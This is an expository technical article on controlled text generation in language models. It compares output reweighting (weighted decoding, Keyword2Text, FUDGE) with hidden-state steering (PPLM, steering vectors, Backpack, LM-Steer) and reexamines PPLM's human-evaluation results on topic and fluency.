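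The number of dimensions explains why the logits of some unlisted words have to change, but not why those words are related to the listed ones. The most likely reason is training. "Planet" and "astronaut" tend to be plausible next words after similar text, so the model has to give both high logits for similar hidden states, and it can do so by giving them similar output vectors.

The limit may matter little for ordinary text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that it restricts real models only in part. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested how closely logits with 2,560 dimensions, the size of the hidden state in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, could match the words that followed a sample of contexts. The fit was surprisingly good, and the trained model did not fully use this capacity. But in ordinary text about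 space, "rocket" and "moon" both become more likely. A distribution in which "moon" becomes eleven times as likely relative to "rocket" is more unusual, and the test gives no reason to expect that a hidden state can produce it.

Godey and Artzi also measured how much of a desired change in the logits can be produced by changing the hidden state. They took the training gradients, which raise the word that came next in the text and lower all the others, and split each into a part that some change of hidden state could produce and a part that none could. PPLM's objective has exactly this kind of gradient when its list contains one word. In models from five families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, the unreachable part had 95–99% of the gradient's length. The two parts are at right angles, so the reachable part still had roughly 14–31%. Trying to raise one word and lower the rest in proportion by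 changing the hidden state therefore produces a noticeably different change in the logits.

### Which words move together

The best measurement of how words' probabilities change together comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model's outputs even though the preference is never stated in the training data. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven" or "owl". A student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on prompts of random tokens, with the favoured token left out of the comparison.

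The student acquired the preference anyway. The omitted token's probability on neutral prompts rose from about 0.007% to around 50% in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 60% in a small Qwen model. The setup resembles a target list with one word missing. Training on the other tokens also made the missing one more likely.

Madl then compared each token's gain in logit with how similar its output vector was to the favoured token's. For "seven" in Pythia, the correlation over all the other tokens was 0.56 by Pearson's measure, which is based on a straight-line relation, and 0.44 by Spearman's, which is based only on rankings. The tokens that rose most were "eight", "nine" and "six". For "owl", the tokens that rose most included "eagle" and differently capitalised forms of "owl".

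Correlations of this size leave much of the variation unexplained, but Madl also intervened on the output vectors. Removing the component that the favoured token's vector shared with its nearest neighbours cut that token's probability in the student from about 50% to below 0.1%. Removing an equally large random set of directions had no effect. In another test, Madl left the neighbours out of the comparison as well. Leaving out the nearest 5, 20 and 100 reduced the probability from 49% to 33%, 21% and 3% respectively, while leaving out equally common random tokens did not reduce it.

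These experiments changed the model by training it, whereas PPLM makes temporary edits. The two are more similar than that suggests, because the preference passed to the student just as strongly when Madl froze the output vectors and trained only the earlier parts of the network. The students' hidden states had shifted, and a single direction of shift accounted for over 99% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose, so the logits changed by the same arithmetic, Δh · u(w).

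Some of the words that rise are variants of the intended one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a steering vector trained for reasoning tasks at a model's last layer and lists the tokens whose output vectors matched it best. For one of its two models, the top ten included "final", "Final" and "_final". As with "planet" and "planets", whether these count as new words depends on how a test groups word forms.

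Changing a hidden state can also make unrelated words more likely. Park and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 3 4B from plain verbs toward third-person forms, trying to turn "maintain" into "maintains" after text about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding a steering vector to the hidden state gave a large share of the probability to the word "to" along the way. Their alternative, dual steering, recalculates the direction at each small step to allow for how the output vectors vary under the current probabilities. It moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains" with much less going to other words.

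Dual steering is the hidden-state counterpart of the KL result for weighted decoding. Among all the hidden states that reach a chosen score for the target concept, it searches for the one that changes the next-word probabilities least, although it measures the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. Changing the hidden state can also raise the probability of words outside the target list. Any increase for "to" is an error if the goal is to produce "maintains", but an increase for "astronaut" is welcome if the goal is text about space.

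The similarity between words' output vectors only partly predicts how changing a hidden state will affect other words. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told two Llama 3.1 models that they loved a particular number, then asked for their favourite animal. For 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the study compared the similarity between the number's and the animal's output vectors with the score the model gave the animal. The average correlation was 0.188 in the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.108 in the one with 70 billion.

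Hidden states still controlled the answers. Velmurugan copied the hidden state at the answer position from one number prompt into another, halfway through the network. In the larger model, the animal scores then mostly followed the prompt the state came from. In the smaller one, they hardly changed unless Velmurugan copied the state at a later layer.

The two studies are compatible. Output-vector similarity predicts which words rise together only if the final hidden state moves roughly along the output vector of the favoured word. After many layers of computation, the state can move in another direction, and the similarity between two words is then a poor guide to how the score of either will change. Velmurugan also tested word pairs with no obvious connection in meaning, in one pair of models, so the low correlations may not apply to "planet" and "astronaut". They are still evidence against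 using a table of similar output vectors to predict what PPLM will do in a large model.

### What happens as the push gets stronger

The four-word example also shows why a related word's gain may not last. Suppose the hidden state keeps moving in the same direction, (1.375, −0.375), by larger and larger steps:

| Step size | planet | astronaut | butter | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
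| 0.25 | 38.0% | 30.5% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 67.0% | 27.9% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 14.8% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 2.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

"Astronaut" peaks at about 32% and falls below its starting probability once the step size passes about 1.2. It is still more likely than under weighted decoding, which would leave it at 1.0% when "planet" reaches 97.1%. But at that strength, both methods produce little except "planet", the listed word.

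*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that this rise and fall is the normal pattern in a simplified model. The paper studied the most common kind of steering vector, which is the difference between the average hidden state for texts that show the target concept and the average for an equal number of texts that do not.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, and that each piece of preceding text contains tokens from only one concept. A token is assumed to have one probability after text about its own concept and a lower one after any other text. The proof also assumes that the model can give each text whatever hidden state it needs and has learned all the probabilities perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real text mixes concepts and that abstract concepts rarely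 correspond to neat sets of tokens.

Each token z then has a score M(z), which is the average logarithm of its probability after the target texts minus the same average after the others. Steering with strength α gives

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σᵥ p(v) e^(αM(v))

In this model, adding a steering vector is the same as weighted decoding with a separate multiplier, e^(αM(z)), for each token. Words missing from a target list can also become more likely, because their multipliers come from the texts used to build the vector rather than from a list.

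The formula also explains the peaks. As α grows, the logarithm of a token's probability changes at a rate of M(z) minus the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering keeps raising that average because it shifts probability toward high-scoring tokens. A token's probability therefore rises while its score is above the average and falls once the average passes it.

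Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at a lower steering strength than tokens within it, and some become less likely as soon as steering starts. The highest-scoring target tokens keep gaining probability as strength increases and eventually share all of it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from different assumptions and reaches a related result, that a concept's log odds change linearly with steering strength.

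The end point is slightly different in a real transformer because most designs rescale the hidden state before computing the logits, which limits the state's length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at very high strengths the logits settle at fixed values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt.

Experiments tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. For each combination of model and concept, they tracked the eight tokens that were most probable at a very high steering strength, from that strength down to zero. As strength increased, the probability of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while that of a few kept rising. Steering toward medicine raised the probability of "cardiovascular", "neurological" and "patients", and steering toward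 maths raised that of "algebra" and "Pythagorean", without a target list.

These words are weaker evidence that steering reaches beyond a list than they may appear. The team built each steering vector from 500 passages that another model wrote about the concept, and those passages may well have contained the same words. The team also chose which tokens to plot by looking at the steered output, and its table shows only selected examples.

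The results matched the theory less closely in other respects. Steering at early layers brought up fewer words related to the concept. The share of whole responses that another model judged to express the concept usually rose along an S-shaped curve, as the theory predicts, but sometimes dipped partway. In some of these cases, the most probable token had become a dash or a full stop. In another, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly accepted as signs of evil, and giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of that rise.

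Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. In theory, this effect is proportional to the square of the steering strength when the strength is small, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the effect. The measured curves followed this pattern near zero and levelled off at high strengths.

The theorem doesn't cover PPLM because PPLM computes a new direction for every token. Still, its collapse into "experiment" at large step sizes looks much like the same concentration on a few words. Any comparison with weighted decoding therefore has to test both methods at several strengths, since a related word can gain probability at one strength and lose it at the next.

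## Reweighting rules that credit unlisted words

Plain weighted decoding makes "rocket" less likely on every draw because it gives every unlisted word the same multiplier, not because it acts at the output. If an edit to the hidden state changes each word's probability from p(w) to q(w), multiplying each p(w) by q(w)/p(w) at the output produces the same distribution. In the four-word example, these multipliers are 2.68 for "planet", 1.12 for "astronaut", 0.03 for "butter" and 0.17 for "the".

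For a single draw, then, an output rule can do anything that an edited hidden state can, provided someone knows the right multipliers. With m(w) for the multiplier of word w, the new probability is

p̃(w) = m(w) · p(w) / Σᵥ m(v) · p(v)

The divisor is the average multiplier, weighted by the original probabilities. A word gains probability if its multiplier is above that average. In the plain form, unlisted words have a multiplier of 1 and the average is above 1, so they all lose probability. To raise the probability of "rocket", a rule needs information that connects the word to the topic.

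### Boosting words that resemble the guide word

The simplest source is a table of word similarities. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, introduced a method named Keyword2Text. The user supplies a guide word g, and the software adds a bonus to the score of every word w:

score(w) = log p(w) + λ · max(0, cos(w, g))

Here cos(w, g) is the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors are separate from the language model's own output vectors and come from GloVe, a published collection based on which words occur near each other in large amounts of text. The control strength is λ, and the max keeps the rule from penalising dissimilar words.

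The next table applies the rule to the seven words that might follow "The children drew a". The guide word is "planet" and the similarities are invented.

| Word | Similarity to "planet" | No boost | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.1 | 40.6% | 25.8% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| cat | 0 | 24.6% | 12.8% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |
| moon | 0.7 | 14.9% | 31.5% | 41.1% | 17.9% |
| tree | 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
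| rocket | 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| planet | 1 | 3.3% | 12.8% | 41.1% | 80.2% |
| comet | 0.6 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

At λ = 2, "rocket" rises from 5.5% to 7.8%, although the user never listed it. If the bonus had gone to "planet" alone, "rocket" would have fallen to 4.5%. "House" was 7.4 times as likely as "rocket" before the bonus, and at λ = 5 the two are equally likely, so the ratio between unlisted words is no longer constant.

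The probability of "rocket" peaks near λ = 2.5 and then declines, as it can for related words under a steering vector. The formula has the same form as the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, with similarity in place of their score M, so at high strength the guide word gets nearly all the probability.

When there are several guide words, the software uses each candidate's similarity to the closest one that has not yet appeared. Pascual and colleagues also tried adding up the similarities to all the guide words, but repeated four-word sequences then made up 30.0% of the text, compared with 3.5% under the closest-word rule.

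A fixed λ does not guarantee that a guide word appears, so the full method increases it as the text grows:

λₜ = λ₀ · exp(c(t − s) / (T − n − s))

In this formula, t is the current position, s is the position of the last guide word to appear, T is the maximum length and n is the number of guide words still missing. For a 90-token text with five guide words missing, λ₀ = 5 and c = 3 (a value chosen for illustration), the strength is about 22 at token 42 and 97 at token 84. At token 85, only just enough room is left for the missing words, so the software makes λ infinite and writes them one after another. It also blocks the end-of-text token until every guide word has appeared.

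Pascual and colleagues tested whether boosting similar words helps. They gave GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters, sets of five unrelated guide words and had it write 90 tokens. One version boosted only the guide words, and the other also boosted similar words. Both kept λ fixed, so neither could force a word to appear. Perplexity measures how poorly a second model predicts the text, and a lower figure usually means more fluent writing.

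| λ | Words boosted | Guide words that appeared | Perplexity | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | guide words only | 4.4% | 34.5 | 3.7% |
| 5 | similar words too | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| 10 | guide words only | 52.0% | 46.7 | 7.2% |
| 10 | similar words too | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| 20 | guide words only | 84.4% | 225.9 | 33.0% |
| 20 | similar words too | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |

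Boosting similar words brought in more guide words at every strength, probably because related words created places where a guide word fitted. The evidence about unlisted words is indirect, since the experiment counted guide words and not related words. The scoring may also have favoured the similarity rule, because any word with the right stem counted as a success ("rows" for "row", for example) and only that rule boosted such forms directly.

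Human readers judged the quality of Keyword2Text's output in two studies. In the first, 30 people compared stories generated from the same keywords by Keyword2Text and two rival methods, and chose Keyword2Text most often for fluency, consistency, creativity and overall quality. In the second, GPT-2 continued news articles from their first 30 words. The continuations contained all the keywords with Keyword2Text and none without it. Readers rated the articles guided by Keyword2Text about as fluent and natural as the unguided ones, and better for consistency and overall quality. The journalists' originals scored less than 0.6 points higher than the guided articles on a seven-point scale.

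With λ fixed and one guide word, Keyword2Text amounts to a very long target list with a different bonus for each word. The poetry program Hafez gave all its related words the same bonus. Both treat a word's relatedness as fixed. GloVe has only one vector for "star", so a user who enters "star" as a guide word boosts words about both film and astronomy. Only the model's own probabilities can favour the words that suit the passage.

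### Boosting words for what they lead to

A word can also earn its boost from the text that is likely to follow it. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, built a method on this idea, whose name stands for Future Discriminators for Generation. Let x be the text so far, w a candidate for the next word, and a the event that the finished text has the desired property. The probability of w and a together can be written in two ways:

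P(w | x) · P(a | x, w) = P(a | x) · P(w | x, a)

Dividing by P(a | x) gives the probability of the next word in a text that will turn out to have the property:

P(w | x, a) = P(w | x) · P(a | x, w) / P(a | x)

The divisor P(a | x) is the same for every candidate, which gives the rule that Yang and Klein use:

P(next word | topic) ∝ P(topic achieved later | text so far plus next word) · P(next word)

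The language model supplies the second factor on the right, and a separate predictor estimates the first. A word gains probability if adding it makes the property more likely.

In the seven-word example, suppose the property is that "moon", "planet" or "comet" appears now or later in the passage. The chance of this is 100% if one of those words is chosen now. Suppose it is 50% after "rocket", 10% after "tree" and 5% after "house" or "cat". The average, weighted by the original probabilities, is 27.2%. "Rocket" is above that average, so its probability rises by a factor of 0.50/0.272, from 5.5% to 10.1%. The combined probability of the three listed words rises to 74.6%. Plain weighted decoding with the same total for the listed words would leave "rocket" with 1.8%.

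If the predictor were perfect, this rule would amount to weighted decoding applied to whole passages. Every passage with the property would have its probability divided by P(a), and every other passage would drop to zero. The KL result for single words would then hold for passages too, so no other way of guaranteeing the property would change the model's distribution of passages less. "Rocket" gains probability because it tends to lead to listed words, but the property is still defined by those words. A passage entirely about rockets would therefore drop to zero if it never mentioned the moon, a planet or a comet.

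For topics, Yang and Klein did not require every word on the list to appear, because a text can be on topic with only a few of them. They imagined choosing four words from the list at random and requiring those four. On average, this adds the following to the logit of candidate w, where N is the length of the list and gⱼ is the jth word on it:

(4/N) · Σⱼ log P(gⱼ appears | x, w)

The sum treats the appearances of different words as independent, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate. It also favours broadly topical words more than one might expect. If an unlisted word doubles the chance of every word on an 18-word list, its weight rises by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A listed word that raised only its own chance, from 1% to certainty, would gain a factor of 100^(4/18), about 2.8. In practice a listed word usually makes the others more likely too, but being on the list is no longer the main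 advantage.

Yang and Klein trained the predictor on 10 million passages that GPT-2 medium had generated. Given the beginning of a passage and a word, it predicted whether the word appeared in the rest. They used noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to distinguish real examples from random substitutes and avoids computing a probability for the whole vocabulary. The predictor is a small recurrent network that takes the word as an input, so the same trained network works for every topic list. Other properties need labelled text. For formality, for example, every beginning of a formal text counts as an example of formal text, even if the opening words are neutral.

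One published passage begins "The issue focused on" and later describes "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The Space list contains "Earth" but not "ship". Yang and Klein explain that "mysterious ship" leads easily to "Earth", which would make P(Earth appears | text so far plus "ship") high. This is an interpretation of one sample, and they do not report the predictor's estimates for it. Their counts of related words kept off the list are better evidence, and on that measure FUDGE did better than both plain weighted decoding and PPLM.

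Yang and Klein's poetry experiment is a stricter test of planning. Each system received the first line of a Shakespearean couplet and had to write a second line that had ten syllables and the right stresses, rhymed with the first, and ended a sentence. After a line ending in "fear", FUDGE wrote "That's pretty clear". "Clear" would have fitted the stress pattern two syllables earlier, but "pretty" moved the rhyme to the tenth syllable. Across 154 couplets, FUDGE met all the requirements 44% of the time and a model fine-tuned for the task 21%. PPLM, which edits hidden states, never did. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because its predictors use the model's last hidden layer, where information about stress and rhyme is hard to extract. FUDGE is an output rule, but its predictors had better information because they use the text itself.

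In practice, FUDGE's predictor makes errors and scores only the 200 candidates that the language model ranks highest. A related word ranked 201st gets no credit, however well it would lead into the topic.

### Where the two families overlap

Some methods do not fit neatly under either the output or the hidden state. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new kind of model in which every word has 16 "sense vectors". Each vector raises or lowers the logits of the whole vocabulary in its own fixed pattern, and does not correspond to a dictionary sense. For example, one sense vector of "science" favours "fiction" and "literacy", while another favours "experiments", "clones" and "rats".

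The final hidden state is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far. An ordinary transformer computes the weights, so context determines how much each sense counts but not which words that sense favours. To steer toward a topic, the software ranks all the sense vectors by how strongly they favour the listed words and increases the weights of the highest-ranked ones. At the strongest setting, it multiplies the weights of the top 20% by 3.3 and those of the next 20% by 3. These factors shrink toward 1 as words that fit the sense appear in the text.

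Suppose a sense vector adds 1.0 to the logit of the listed word "experiment" and 0.8 to that of the unlisted word "rats". Multiplying the vector's weight by 2.2 adds another 1.2 and 0.96, respectively. Before renormalization, this makes "experiment" 3.3 times as likely and "rats" 2.6 times as likely. The intervention changes the hidden state, but its effect on each word is as easy to read as a table of biases.

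Hewitt and colleagues compared this method with PPLM on 17 topics, using very short target lists such as "fashion" and "style". A classifier judged whether each text was on topic, and MAUVE, a score whose best value is 1, measured how closely the texts as a whole resembled human writing.

| Method and setting | On topic | Share of listed words in the text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
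| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

At similar rates of success, the Backpack texts relied much less on the listed words, so other words must have done more to convey the topic. However, the two methods ran on different models, a Backpack with 170 million parameters and a transformer with 124 million. Some failures also do not show in the averages. One published Backpack sample at the medium setting consists almost entirely of the word "fashion", and the classifier accepted it as on topic.

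LM-Steer comes from the opposite direction, since it appears to leave the hidden state alone. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, change the output vectors. They train a matrix W on texts with the desired style and replace each output vector u(w) with u(w) + εWu(w), where ε is the control strength. The new logit is

h · (u(w) + εWu(w)) = (h + εWᵀh) · u(w)

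The right-hand side has the original output vectors and a different final hidden state, h + εWᵀh. To check this on the seven-word example, let h be (2, 1) and let εW have the rows (−0.25, 0.5) and (0, 0). The output vector of "rocket" changes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1), and its logit becomes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the hidden state changes instead, it becomes (1.5, 2) while the output vector stays at (0, 1), and the logit is again 1.5 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Either way, the probability of "rocket" rises from 5.5% to 16.0%. Han and colleagues' software shifts the hidden state because this is faster.

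They also point out that adding a fixed steering vector v to the final hidden state is equivalent to weighted decoding with a constant bias for each word, because it changes the logit of each word w by v · u(w) in every context. The match is exact only if nothing rescales the hidden state between the addition and the logits. The equivalence holds in only one direction, because most lists of biases do not correspond to any steering vector.

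LM-Steer's shift, εWᵀh, depends on the hidden state, so it can raise a word's score in one context and lower it in another. Han and colleagues compared LM-Steer with a learned constant bias for each word. When the task was to make GPT-2 large less toxic, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 15.4% of prompts with the constant biases and 8.9% with LM-Steer, compared with 52.0% for an unmodified, smaller GPT-2. The constant biases achieved most of the improvement, and their text had a lower perplexity (18.3, against 28.3 for LM-Steer). The gap between the methods was wider when the task was to continue negative prompts positively: 25.6% of continuations were positive with the constant biases and 41.2% with LM-Steer. Neither task used a target list, so the results are better evidence about the effect of context than about unlisted topic words.

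### Changing when the boost applies and how uneven it is

Other researchers kept the same source for the weights but adjusted their strength. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, observed that steering damages a text mainly where the topic does not fit. For example, when steered toward military topics, PPLM wrote that the potato was "one of the world's first war weapons", where unsteered GPT-2 favoured words such as "vegetables" and "crops".

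CAT-PAW multiplies the control strength at each position by P/τ, where P is the total probability of the listed words and τ is a threshold. This weakens the steering where listed words are unlikely and strengthens it where they are already plausible. In a passage generated with CAT-PAW, the potato became one of the world's first major crops, and the British navy appeared later.

Applying this rule to a plain target list would not help unlisted words, which would still share a single multiplier, and could make their losses worse. With a base multiplier of 11 and an invented threshold of 10%, the multiplier falls to about 2 where the list has 3% of the probability, and each unlisted word keeps 97% of its probability instead of 77%. Where the list has 30%, which is also where "rocket" would have fitted best, the multiplier rises to 11³, or 1,331, and each unlisted word keeps only 0.25% instead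 of 25%.

Gu and colleagues applied CAT-PAW to methods whose weights already differ between unlisted words, including FUDGE and PPLM. They asked for positive continuations of "My dog died" and "The food is awful". At each method's best setting, CAT-PAW raised the average positivity score from 52% to 58% for FUDGE and from 53% to 58% for PPLM, with almost no change in perplexity.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, dealt with weights that are too uneven. They trained two prefixes, small sets of vectors placed before the text, one to make GPT-2 write positively and the other to make it write negatively. A word's weight is its probability under the positive prefix divided by the sum of its probabilities under both. In their example, "good" has a probability of 10% under the positive prefix and 1% under the negative one, which gives it a weight of 0.91. The probabilities for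 "of" are 3% and 5%, which give it a weight of 0.375. After "The painting", these weights could lead the model to produce "good" where the grammar calls for "of".

Air-Decoding first replaces each probability p with −1/ln p, which preserves the words' ranking but brings the values closer together. The weights become 0.67 for "good" and 0.46 for "of". The method then raises each weight to a high power, 60 in the topic experiments with GPT-2 medium, so small differences between weights still have large effects.

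Because the weights come from example texts, a topical word can become more probable without being listed. On four news topics, a classifier judged 97.2% of the texts from Air-Decoding to be on topic, compared with 94.3% for GeDi, an earlier method that also derives its weights from models trained on each topic. Perplexity was 31 for Air-Decoding and 104 for GeDi. The classifier and the prefixes were trained on different articles from the same news collection, so part of the success may reflect that collection's style. *DTPA* (2025) found that Air-Decoding's control tends to weaken as a text gets longer, and suggested that this happens because the model's attention to the prefix decreases.

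### Data, access and computing time

Every method that gives unlisted words their own weights costs more than plain weighted decoding.

| Method | Data | Access to the model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword2Text | ready-made GloVe vectors | scores for the whole vocabulary | one addition per word in the vocabulary at each step |
| FUDGE | 10 million generated passages for topics; labelled texts for formality | scores of the top 200 candidates | up to 15 minutes for 420 passages |
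| Backpack | about 50 billion tokens to train a new model | full | about 1.4 times that of a matching transformer |
| LM-Steer | labelled texts | output vectors or final hidden state | 1.24 times that of the base model |
| CAT-PAW, simple version | a word list | scores of the listed words | one sum per step, on top of the method it adjusts |
| Air-Decoding | 5,000 texts for each style or topic | scores, and the ability to insert a trained prefix | three model runs per token for sentiment |

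PPLM needs no training for word lists but is by far the slowest. Yang and Klein report that it took a few hours to generate 420 passages, which FUDGE generated in 15 minutes. Han and colleagues report that PPLM took 270 times as long to run as the base model. They also found that LM-Steer could learn from as few as 30 labelled texts, although it needed more than 3,000 to balance low toxicity and fluency well.

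Access may matter more than speed for someone using a commercial model. Keyword2Text with a fixed λ needs only a constant bias for each token, so a service that lets users set per-token biases could run an approximate version limited to the most similar words. FUDGE needs new biases after every token, so it would require a separate request for each token and a service that returns the scores of 200 candidates.

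## Human judgements of topic and fluency

Dathathri and colleagues made their claim about unlisted words to explain the results of an experiment with human judges. They ran the experiment in 2019 on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model in common use today, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The design matters more, because it determines how much evidence the scores provide for or against the explanation.

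### The topic experiment

The team used word lists to define seven topics: science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. For each topic, GPT-2 continued 20 opening phrases of the kind students use in essays, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on". Each version of the method produced three passages for every phrase and topic, 420 in total. The four versions were ordinary GPT-2, GPT-2 with reranking (keeping the passages in which the listed words scored highest), GPT-2 with edited hidden states, and full PPLM, which used both.

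Nine hired annotators read the passages in pairs, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. Three annotators judged each pair. Each picked the passage that fitted the topic better, or answered "both" or "neither", and the majority answer was used. They also rated the fluency of each passage from 1 to 5.

Separate comparisons test full PPLM against weighted decoding on all seven topics, and against CTRL, the model trained with control codes, on the five topics for which it had a suitable code. The last column of the table gives the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so a lower figure means more repetition.

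| Version | On topic | Fluency | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 0.37 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 0.38 |
| Hidden-state change only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 0.36 |
| Full PPLM | 51.7% | 3.52 | 0.36 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 | 0.29 |
| Full PPLM, judged against weighted decoding | 47.8% | 3.87 | – |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| Full PPLM, judged against CTRL | 56.0% | 3.61 | – |

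Weighted decoding produced on-topic passages about three times as often as ordinary GPT-2. Full PPLM did 12 points better in the direct comparison, and its passages read more fluently.

Weighted decoding produced more repetitive text than PPLM, as one would expect of a method that keeps favouring the same listed words. Sampling might also account for the difference, because weighted decoding drew each token from the five most probable candidates and PPLM from ten, which gives PPLM more variety regardless of the steering. PPLM's step for discarding repetitive passages does not explain the difference, because the version without that step also scored 0.36.

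The team reports a perplexity, the automatic measure of fluency, of 32 for weighted decoding and 44 for full PPLM, where lower is better. But its seven perplexities for weighted decoding by topic average 42, so most of that difference may be an error in the summary figure.

### Confounds in the comparison

The team never directly compared weighted decoding with the hidden-state change alone, which is the comparison needed to test whether hidden states explain the result. They wrote that the hidden-state change alone outperformed weighted decoding, but its 46.9% and weighted decoding's 35.7% come from different sets of pairs. In two of its three pairings, the hidden-state version was compared with text from ordinary GPT-2, with or without reranking. Weighted decoding was always compared with full PPLM. A mildly topical passage looks better beside one that is off topic, so weighted decoding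 probably had the harder test. Full PPLM scored 51.7% on the seven topics in one set of pairs and 47.8% in the other, although a difference of that size could be chance.

Reranking also helped full PPLM in its direct comparison with weighted decoding. In the four-way comparison, reranking raised the score of the hidden-state change by 4.8 points. If it added as much in the direct comparison, other factors account for about seven points of the 12-point gap. With 420 passages on each side, such a gap typically varies by three or four points by chance.

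"Everything else" includes the control strength. The team reports weighted decoding at a single multiplier, 11, but gave PPLM a step size it had found to work well. Results from one multiplier can't show whether weighted decoding was near its best.

Sampling from only the five most probable tokens further limits the effect of a weak boost. Suppose the fifth most probable unlisted token has a probability of 4% and the tenth has 1.5%. With a multiplier of 11, a listed word needs a starting probability of about 0.36% to displace the fifth, but only 0.14% to displace the tenth. If its starting probability is between those two thresholds, top-5 sampling still excludes it despite the boost.

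Dathathri and colleagues also concluded that changing hidden states is more effective than reweighting the output, because reranking added so little to ordinary GPT-2. But reranking, unlike weighted decoding, can only choose among passages the model has already written. If one passage in nine is on topic, even a perfect judge choosing the best three out of ten would end up with only about 36% on topic. The low score is therefore better evidence of how rarely GPT-2 wrote on topic than of how well boosting words works.

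### Results by topic

The results differ greatly between topics, which the averages do not show. In the next table, the figures for weighted decoding come from the direct comparison and the others from the four-way comparison.

| Topic | Entries on the list | Ordinary GPT-2 | Hidden-state change only | Full PPLM | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 18 | 7.2% | 4.7% (probably 47%) | 45.0% | 10.0% |
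| Politics | 47 | 20.0% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| Science | 48 | 24.4% | 49.4% | 61.7% | 40.0% |
| Law | about 130 | 6.7% | 28.9% | 40.6% | 63.3% |
| Military | about 150 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 33.3% |
| Computers | about 175 | 8.3% | 5.8% (probably 58%) | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| Religion | more than 200 | 5.2% | 56.9% | 54.2% | 28.3% |

The space and computers entries for the hidden-state change, printed as 4.7% and 5.8%, look like misprints for 47% and 58%. As printed, the column averages 33.8%, well below the reported 46.9% and slightly below weighted decoding's 35.7%. With 47% and 58%, the average would be 47.3%. The number of judgements also suggests misprints. Each version had 60 passages per topic, and each passage appeared in three pairs, which makes 180 verdicts. No whole number of verdicts out of 180 rounds to 4.7% or 5.8%, but 85 and 104 round to 47% and 58%.

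The team calls computers and space harder to control than religion, science and politics, which fits the printed figures better. For computers, though, that is hard to reconcile with full PPLM's 64.4%, its second-best result. A misprint is still much more likely, but the claim that the hidden-state change beat weighted decoding on average depends on there being one.

Weighted decoding scored higher than full PPLM on law and the military. On space it hardly improved on ordinary GPT-2, with 6 of 60 passages on topic. The legal list contains "case", "claim", "evidence", "argument" and "opinion", which all fit easily after an essay opening, so a multiplier of 11 can make them likely. The space words "comet" and "starship" are so unlikely there that they stay unlikely after the boost.

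Space therefore looks like the best case for the claim about unlisted words, but it is not conclusive. The 18-word list leaves out most of the vocabulary of space, and Dathathri and colleagues favour this as the explanation for the low score. A fixed multiplier also has little effect on a list of rare words, and that alone would produce the same score. Running the space topic again with multipliers of 50 or 500 would have helped to separate the two explanations.

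The length of the list also doesn't predict the results. Religion had the longest list but weighted decoding's second-lowest score. Its list includes "Effect", "Issue", "Relationship" and "Weight", and boosting these words can add them to an essay without making it religious. Still, the hidden-state change used the same list, without reranking, and was on topic twice as often. The ratio was about the same for politics. These two topics are the best evidence in the data that changing hidden states works better, though the methods differed in strength and sampling here too.

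### Sentiment, where no word list was involved

A second experiment helps check the explanation because it used sentiment instead of a target list. The team trained a small classifier on film reviews and used it to steer GPT-2 toward very positive or very negative text after 15 openings, such as "The chicken" and "The painting". For weighted decoding, the same classifier supplied the multipliers by scoring the text so far with each candidate added, so no word was "unlisted".

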